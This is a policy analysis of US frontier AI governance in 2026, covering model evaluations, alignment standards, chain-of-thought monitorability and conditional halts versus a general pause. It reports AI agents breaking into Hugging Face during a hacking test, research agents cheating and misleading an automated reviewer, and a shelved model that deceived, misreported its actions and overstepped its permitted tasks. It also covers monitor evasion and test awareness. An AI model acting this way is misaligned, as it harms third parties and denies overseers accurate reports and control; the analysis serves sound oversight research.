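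In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. IAPS regards the attack as the first of its kind. Evaluators can normally assume that a dangerous result stays in the laboratory, but this one affected a real company. The incident is strong evidence that testing needs its own safeguards, but weaker evidence that tests fail to detect hacking ability, since OpenAI was looking for that ability at the time.

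### Which failures money can fix

One response is that governments should improve the tests. Rosen and Covino call evaluations the foundation of any system for governing models before release. They want CAISI, the defence research agency DARPA and the Energy Department's laboratories to fund research on test awareness, propensity and whether safeguards work. They also want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models and to start testing for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research. CAISI holds most of the federal government's technical expertise on frontier AI, but no statute establishes it. Rosen and Covino ask Congress to establish it in law and give it at least $84 million a year. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have given it $100 million a year.

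Money would help most with saturated benchmarks and small trials. CAISI could pay specialists to write harder questions and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. It could also pay for larger uplift trials. Researchers would need about 1,000 participants, more than six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 11%. A government could easily afford a trial of that size, though it would be expensive for a non-profit.

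Longer tasks are also affordable. Suppose CAISI wanted 100 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, or 160 hours, and paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each one:

100 × 160 × 3 × $100 = $4.8 million

This is less than 6% of the budget IAPS proposes. But each attempt would still take a month, and someone would first have to design and check the tasks. Quadrupling the budget of an eight-week laboratory trial would not let it finish in two weeks. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months, so evaluators may finish measuring a model after its developer has replaced it. Evaluators can start earlier if they prepare tests in advance, which requires steady funding and a good guess about which dangers come next.

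Spending more on better-isolated computers and on staff to watch the agents would make another escape less likely. But a realistic test of hacking gives an agent the tools and network connections that an attacker would have, and these also make it harder to contain. An evaluator could build a convincing copy of the internet instead, but a capable agent might notice the difference and change its behavior.

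Researchers may not solve the problem of test awareness by any given date. More funding improves the odds, and evaluators could meanwhile make tests look more like ordinary use or study how models behave after release. Until these methods work, a regulator should treat a dangerous result as a reason to act but a reassuring one as incomplete evidence. Under that rule, testing alone could not show that a highly capable model was safe. The developer would also need safeguards that work even if the model is more dangerous than its test scores indicate.

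However many evaluators CAISI hired, it would have no right to see a company's internal models without legal authority. The negotiated agreements that IAPS wants would work least well with a company that had something to hide, so CAISI needs statutory access of the kind in ARI's blueprint.

A company can leave evaluators too little time even when they have a good test and full access. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often test models under intense commercial pressure, which makes errors more likely. STREAM recommends that developers state how long they had to interpret the results before release, but it sets no minimum. A law could set one at little public expense, and could apply it before a company's employees start using the model as well as before public release.

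## Whether alignment methods will be good enough to require

Tests can miss a misaligned model, so developers also need safeguards against misalignment and loss of control. ARI's blueprint would set a federal minimum for these safeguards. Congress can require adequate safeguards even if none exist, so development could continue under the rule only if researchers already have them or can find them in time.

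Alignment methods could be good enough to require without solving alignment completely. A developer can train a model to follow its instructions, and can also limit the damage if it doesn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. A regulator could judge the combination as a whole, but would have to judge it again for each more capable model, because a sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next.

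### What the groups have said

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that misaligned AI could be dangerous. It asks the government to fund research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), robustness, safety and security. This suggests that ARI considers today's methods incomplete, but it doesn't estimate how hard the problem is in either its priorities page or its blueprint. ARI wants standards to be based on models' capabilities and developers' conduct, not on "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". This keeps speculation out of the rules, but the regulator would have to judge alignment mainly from behaviour already observed.

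Writing for IAPS, Rosen and Covino want CAISI to test for loss of control, but they say existing methods cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work. A regulator would need that measurement to decide whether a safeguard was adequate.

At GovAI, any view on how difficult alignment is would belong to individual researchers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote the paper while at Google DeepMind.

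### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods cannot align a superhuman system and that nobody would get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without writing its goals or being able to read them from the numbers. Many different drives could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. The two compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet without the calories. A superhuman AI might likewise satisfy its drives in ways its developers didn't foresee. It could also reach almost any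 goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that testing cannot settle whether an alignment method will work. Developers can safely test the method only on systems too weak to overpower them, but it has to work on a later system that is strong enough to do so. If it fails then, nobody will be able to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop this development worldwide.

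The comparison with evolution is the weaker part. Evolution never checked what people wanted, whereas a developer can examine a model, find an unwanted tendency and train it again. The point about irreversible failure doesn't depend on the comparison. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of catching every serious flaw in each of ten successive models. If it can recover from failures, it will suffer about one for every twenty models and learn from each. If any failure is final, its chance of getting through all ten is much worse than 95%:

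0.95^10 ≈ 60%

One can object that this assumes a sharp line between systems that people can correct and systems they cannot. An AI might do a great deal of damage long before it could take permanent control, and such failures would be informative. The disagreement is mainly about how much warning they would give, which depends partly on how quickly capabilities grow.

### Learning from weaker systems

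The case for iterative progress is that developers can find flaws in weaker systems, while the harm from mistakes is still tolerable, and use what they learn to fix stronger ones. This works if the flaws appear in the weaker systems, someone notices them, and the fixes also work on stronger systems. ARI's rising minimum standard fits this view.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its own models and found that biased reasoning, which a model can use to rationalise a forbidden action, had decreased across its production models over time. It thinks, with some evidence, that changes to its training environments explain the improvement. But its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve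 without leaving the permitted area. Iteration worked as intended here, but only because the failures that the audits missed were survivable.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested more directly whether repairs carry over. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and compared the results.

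The researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or capacity to follow instructions.

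Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so some of it would be luck.

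A second experiment more closely resembled the problem of aligning a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, reached 72%.

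These results are good evidence that developers can reduce problems they know how to measure, and that some fixes transfer to more capable models. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of capability and Opus 4.8 scored 158, a small difference compared with the gap between human and superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot address failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that some failures may appear only after days of independent work.

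Setting a minimum would also be hard. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% on this audit, so it would have passed if a regulator had required 70% and failed if the regulator had required 80%. The regulator couldn't tell from the score which minimum would prevent a disaster, because the remaining 28% could consist of minor faults or include a rare and very dangerous one.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. The monitor that caught the cheating read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

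### Models that became less obedient

A newer OpenAI model behaved worse than its predecessor, which is a problem for the iterative argument. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

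OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the company is struggling to get a model to persist through obstacles without overstepping its limits. OpenAI did not know what had caused the decline and planned to investigate. It intends to build later versions on the same base model and reward the right behaviour in training.

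The decision shows that alignment tests can find a problem before release, and that a company will sometimes act on the result at a commercial cost. However, the press accounts give no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI's standard was sensible.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published figures for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The institute placed models in simulated security exercises and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target through software it relies on, without authorisation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates:

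| Model | Runs with a completed, unauthorised attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs Astra took actions that its reasoning had labelled out of scope. The tests left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. A more capable model can also complete more attacks without being more inclined to attempt them. Even so, results worsened across three successive models while OpenAI was trying to improve their alignment.

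OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. After another incident in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those measures help contain a misaligned model but do not make it better aligned. Outside reviewers had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

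### Whether people can still read the reasoning

If developers rely on catching misaligned behaviour, it matters whether monitors can still learn anything from a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI has said that monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if the monitoring system had been running.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), an IAPS report, collects statements from the three leading developers. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Astra can do many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning, and it is much better at controlling what its reasoning reveals, although this control doesn't prove that it hides anything. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos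 models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible.

Press reports suggested that Astra uses a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Such designs may be faster and more capable, so a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable could lose ground to one that doesn't. In IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo had already proposed a way to decide when developers need to coordinate on keeping reasoning readable.

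### What IAPS wants developers to disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators every quarter or with each new model. They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each on how informative and practical it would be. Monitoring fails if any of the five conditions in the table is not met.

| Indicator | Condition it tracks | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
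| Access and architecture | The model still needs written reasoning for complex problems | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | People can read the reasoning | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects how the model reached its answer | Results from several kinds of test |
| Detection | A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviours that evade it |
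| Uplift | Reading the reasoning helps the monitor | Performance with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A researcher can add a hint to a question and see whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer. Altering or deleting steps shows whether the model was using them. Rewording the text can expose a hidden code. If performance drops although the meaning is the same, the exact words were carrying information that a reader would miss.

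Uplift is only informative when reported with the detection rates behind it. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 90% when it also reads the reasoning, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the rates for a later model are 60% and 62%, the reasoning has become nearly useless to the monitor. If they are 90% and 92%, the uplift is also 2 points, but monitoring still works because reading the actions is almost enough.

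All three developers already report something on each indicator, and Davies and Bearman infer from this that reporting the full set is feasible. Their audit supports a weaker conclusion, because it rates all three developers' disclosures as full only for uplift and as partial for the other four indicators. The companies also use different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. IAPS leaves the choice of test to developers so that methods can improve and companies find it harder to game a single benchmark. That flexibility would preserve some of the differences criticized in the report, unless a regulator or outside evaluator also ran a common test.

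Industry already accepts part of the idea. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which frontier developers founded, favours publishing monitorability results. It doesn't recommend making internal reasoning public, partly because that could pressure developers to train the reasoning to look good. IAPS would restrict access to qualified outsiders, which is compatible with that position. OpenAI has promised to report monitorability results for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A company that made its reporting conditional in this way could stop reporting as soon as it gave up on readable reasoning, which is an argument for compulsory disclosure.

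Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies share evidence on how a model's design and training affect monitoring. This could give warning before a company commits to a design, but it involves more commercially sensitive information.

Disclosure alone doesn't keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI released Astra despite public criticism of its report on the model. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure may not be enough. The indicators would be more useful to a regulator that could reject safeguards that depend on unreadable reasoning.

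### If no safeguard is adequate

ARI's regulator would have that power, and would have to decide how strict to be. If it limited unauthorised attacks to fewer than one in 1,000 test runs, Astra's rate in the British tests would have to fall by a factor of about 290, though OpenAI's usual safeguards might provide some of that reduction. An examiner would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to show with 95% confidence that a model met the limit. Even those runs would reveal little about a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

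If no developer could meet the standard, ARI's rule would become an open-ended halt. The blueprint calls for stopping development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A dispute about a known method might end in weeks, but if no adequate method exists, the halt would last until somebody invents one. All the covered developers would probably lack such a method, so they would all have to stop. The regulator could not end the halt by lowering the standard, because ARI would forbid any reduction in the safety margin. ARI would also let the regulator demand more than any developer has shown to be feasible.

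A regulator facing that outcome would be under heavy pressure to accept the best safeguards available. Development would then continue with whatever risk those safeguards left, and federal approval might make the models look safer than they were. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, these are the only two possibilities for superhuman systems, and their main disagreement with ARI is over whether a regulator would refuse every application. If the iterative argument is right, a strict standard might cause delays, but researchers would eventually meet it.

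The regulator could make the choice easier by matching the standard to what a model could do if it were misaligned. A model that cannot escape its isolated environment would need less evidence that it is aligned than one that can. A participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of models that reason without words, suggests a similar test based on whether the monitor is still stronger than the model. A developer that failed this test could get out of a halt by improving its monitoring, if that is possible, or by undoing the change that made the model harder to read, if it is willing to give up the capability the change brought.

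A halt could also delay the research needed to lift it. Chen and colleagues needed capable models to run their experiments, and an early version of a frontier model to test whether the results carried over. ARI's blueprint does not specify whether a developer that had to stop could keep using its models for alignment research. A ban on that use would take away some of researchers' best tools for finding the missing safeguard, but if the use were allowed, the regulator would have to make sure that the research did not turn into work on a more capable model.

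## Conditional halts in place of a general pause

GovAI researchers, IAPS and ARI have proposed conditional halts. Under ARI's blueprint, for example, a developer whose safeguards fell short would have to stop until it had better ones. Pause advocates want every frontier developer to stop first, without waiting for a particular model to fail, and to resume only after somebody has shown that it is safe.

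### What pause advocates ask for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the best-known request for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

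In October 2025 FLI published a shorter statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably. They set no compute limit and named no enforcement body, so developers could not tell from the statement when they would have to stop.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, supplied such details in a draft treaty a month later. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for ARI's proposed duties. Members would also ban research leading towards superintelligence, track chips and check how their owners used them.

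Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a summary of the bill defined superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Depending on how officials measured that, the permanent ban could cover systems not much more capable than today's.

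| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refused |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific agreement and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research | Until development no longer risks catastrophe | Member governments, by tracking and inspecting chips |
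| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all of the most advanced development | Permanently for superintelligence, otherwise until safety rules exist | A new cabinet-level agency |

None of the four depends on a test result. The temporary part of the Sanders–Casar bill is the closest to ARI's plan, since both would end with a federal regulator enforcing safety rules. They differ in what companies may do while the regulator writes the rules.

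### GovAI's coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a halt that several companies would share. Felstead summarises the scheme in their paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, in five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers are told, and pause development of similar models.
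4. The dangerous capability is investigated and made safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step goes beyond an ordinary safety framework because a company would stop in response to a competitor's test result. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous result would therefore lose less ground to rivals whose models may have the same capability.

The scheme would also become stricter as models became more dangerous. Suppose four developers each test three models a year, and each model has a 10% chance of failing in a way that halts all four developers. That would cause an average of 1.2 pauses a year. If each pause lasted two months and none overlapped, every developer would be halted for about 2.4 months a year. If 30% of models failed, that would rise to 7.2 months. Conditional halts could thus come close to a general pause without anyone having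 to decide in advance when AI had become too dangerous. But developers who might lose seven months a year would also have a strong reason to choose easier tests.

Alaga and Schuett described several versions, which carry different risks under antitrust law, which bars agreements that restrict competition. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but rivals need not follow. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier because courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and a company that loses such a case can owe triple damages. In another version, each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output.

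Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. Engineers once told the Supreme Court that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. The notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a specified threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

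ARI's halting conditions would be legal duties of this kind, but they would apply to each developer separately. If one company's model failed, ARI's blueprint would not automatically stop competitors from building similar ones. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies generally concentrate on prevention and neglect planning a joint response in case it fails. The company that prepares a joint response pays for it, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests borrowing three practices from nuclear safety and pandemic planning: advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums.

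### IAPS's plan for models already in use

IAPS published its own work on stopping in September 2023. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, described what a developer could do if a model proved dangerous after release. They listed five kinds of correction, from mildest to most severe:

- **Users:** block particular people or groups, or allow only approved customers.
- **Frequency:** limit how many requests a user can make or how many applications can use the model.
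- **Capabilities:** filter dangerous answers, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks.
- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, turn off its computers, delete it, or keep it out of service until an independent review approves its return.

A developer would first decide what evidence triggers each correction and who may order it. It would then monitor the model, apply a correction when necessary, and investigate the cause before restoring service. Some triggers would have to be automatic because a software failure can do damage before managers have time to meet. In 2012 a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour.

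In one of the paper's fictional cases, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model secretly takes over other customers' requests to obtain more computing power. Customer complaints trigger an automatic limit, and the head of the security team orders a full shutdown while senior managers are asleep. The company then urges its competitors not to release any new model that took more than 70% as much training compute as this one until researchers can test for this kind of behaviour. If the competitors agreed, one company's emergency would stop releases across much of the industry.

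Withdrawing a popular model would be harder now than in earlier cases. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. A shutdown now could break customers' products and, in some industries, endanger lives. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended arranging substitute systems beforehand and writing contracts that allow emergency interruptions. They also expected cautious companies to lose customers to less cautious ones, and suggested regulation or financial incentives to offset that disadvantage.

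These corrections work only while the developer controls the model, so they can't be used to recall published or stolen weights. They also concern models with outside customers, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. A company could continue training during any of the five corrections, so it might withdraw one model while building a more dangerous successor.

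### ARI's emergency order

ARI's emergency order would also cover training. It is meant for dangers that existing safety standards did not anticipate. ARI would let senior officials in named offices order a developer to stop developing, internally using or releasing a model. They could also require a particular safeguard or recall a model from service.

An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court should uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The developer could appeal.

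Under ARI's plan, officials would not have to build a case from nothing in three days, because examiners already working with the developer must immediately report any imminent severe risk that the developer's framework and the federal standards do not cover. The examiners' findings can support an order.

The requirement for *imminent* harm is a bigger obstacle, as a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official who agreed with him might want to stop the training run that would produce such agents. A court, however, could easily find the harm severe but not imminent, because the agents would not exist yet.

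ARI proposes writing halting conditions into each developer's safety framework, so that officials rarely need the emergency power. A framework could require training to stop when a model reaches a specified test result, even if no disaster is close, which makes these conditions more important than the emergency order for dangers that build slowly. They would also be less open to political abuse, because developers would know them in advance. But the trigger must be low enough, and developers would write the first frameworks before the regulator had set minimum standards.

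Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for less when it lists the minimum that any federal law must contain. The law must include a clear procedure to "prohibit, restrict, or pause" a model's deployment in the most serious cases. ARI's blueprint also includes stopping development, but this minimum does not, so a law that did not regulate training might still satisfy it.

Two bills in Congress would also help the government stop a dangerous system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. A legal power to halt a model is of little use if the developer lacks the technical means to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers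 to maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

### If China does not stop

The most common objection to a general pause is that China would keep developing AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie argued in October that a global pause would be difficult to enforce.

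The difficulty of enforcing a treaty would depend heavily on the size of the training runs it banned. Location checks and inspections could help find large clusters of chips. At the chip speed in the earlier example, a 96-day run at MIRI's limit would need 300 chips, compared with 30,000 at ARI's threshold. Finding 300 chips in a country that wanted to hide them would be much harder than finding 30,000. MIRI's proposed ban on research would be even harder to verify, because a few people can develop a better algorithm in an ordinary office.

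A higher limit would be easier to verify but would leave more room for dangerous systems as algorithms improved. Pause advocates can reply that a treaty does not need to catch every violator at once, because developers limited to small, hidden clusters would at least progress more slowly than if they could build openly with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Casar answers the objection differently, saying that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. That is plausible for a developer that mostly copies, but not for one that can make its own advances. Followers would also have time to catch up before they ran out of models to copy. If they were six to nine months behind, which is one estimate for open models, a six-month American pause could erase most of the lead. Casar wants the pause paired with a verifiable treaty, which would reduce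 this risk if China signed.

A conditional halt does not need China's consent, because the US government would inspect and stop only companies it can already regulate. But it does not make Chinese systems safer. If American officials stopped a model that could build a biological weapon, a Chinese developer could still train a similar one. Weak verification abroad is therefore a good reason to think conditional halts are easier to introduce than a general pause, but not that they are sufficient.

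### Rebound and lost benefits

A pause could also make the next advance more abrupt. If chips and algorithms improve enough each year to triple the effective training a given budget buys, then after a two-year pause a company could spend the same money on a training run effectively nine times as large. It would have skipped the intermediate models, and developers might have learned what to fix from those models' smaller failures. After the six-month pause that FLI requested in 2023, the run would be only about 1.7 times as large, so this objection is much weaker against that request than against a long ban.

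Governments could limit the rebound by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. MIRI's restrictions on research would also slow algorithmic improvement. A halt on one developer causes less of a rebound, since its competitors would keep releasing intermediate models, but this helps only if those models are safe enough to release.

Delay does harm even when it goes smoothly, because people who die during a pause can't benefit from cures found later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

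Pause advocates can accept this and still think the trade worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits each year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay would then lose 2% of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out who bears the losses. It also understates the case for delay, because it counts only lost benefits as the harm of a catastrophe. The choice still depends on whether anyone would use the time well, since a one-year pause that lowered the risk by only half a percentage point would not be worthwhile by this calculation.

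Most of the pause proposals would leave current AI products available. Casar says he does not want to halt all AI development, and MIRI's draft would preserve safe existing applications. A pause would therefore delay benefits that need more capable models, but doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for existing ones.

### Waiting for evidence

Pause advocates' best objection to conditional halts is that evidence of danger may come too late. A halt prevents a disaster only if somebody detects the danger and persuades whoever can order a halt while the model is still under control. Anthropic's audits have missed serious misalignment once. A future system capable enough to hide its intentions and resist correction might cause a disaster before anyone had clear proof that it was dangerous.

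The attack on Hugging Face can be used to argue for either conditional halts or a general pause. Defenders of conditional halts can call it a useful warning, but nobody stopped the agents in time, and the next group of agents might be more capable. Amodei says it is a mistake to dismiss the incident just because the damage was small.

It would help to set the trigger lower, so that a regulator required a halt when a model came within a wide margin of a dangerous capability instead of when harm was close. That would produce more false alarms and more time spent stopped, and a low enough trigger would work much like a pause. Unlike a pause, though, a conditional halt would still let development continue when tests missed a danger.

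### The pacing debate of 2026

Until 2026 the idea of slowing AI came mostly from outside the leading companies. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought stopping alone would only change which company was in front.

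On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, which is a much smaller request than asking governments to slow it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

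Elected officials soon asked for more. On 3 September, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) urged tech companies to slow down in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, speaking for the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the same day.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about aligning powerful models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly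 reduce the risk.

His point about 2023 is reasonable for alignment experiments but weaker for governance. Governments could have spent that time learning to verify a slowdown, something companies' employees were still asking them to do three years later.

Americans for Responsible Innovation responded by pressing for regulation it already wanted. The same day, it asked the government to make the evaluator pledge enforceable. Four days later, it joined more than two dozen organisations and AI safety leaders in urging Congress not to pass a federal framework without clear safety standards.

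President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and Johnson said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving that decision to companies. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic's chief executive proposed how to slow the race while the company was leading it and preparing to go public.

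In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

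These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop unless its rivals do. But they lasted only weeks, and each company decided when to start again, so they are poor evidence that a company would accept a year-long halt or one controlled by an outsider.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He nevertheless proposes legislation that could block a model's training or use when its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safety. This conditional halt brings his position closer to ARI's blueprint than Anthropic's leaked bill had been. In an October statement reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether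 and how to turn the pacing ideas into law.

Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six waits of 60 to 90 days, or 26 waits of 14 days. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. These measures alone are unlikely to provide the extra year or two he hoped for in his September essay.

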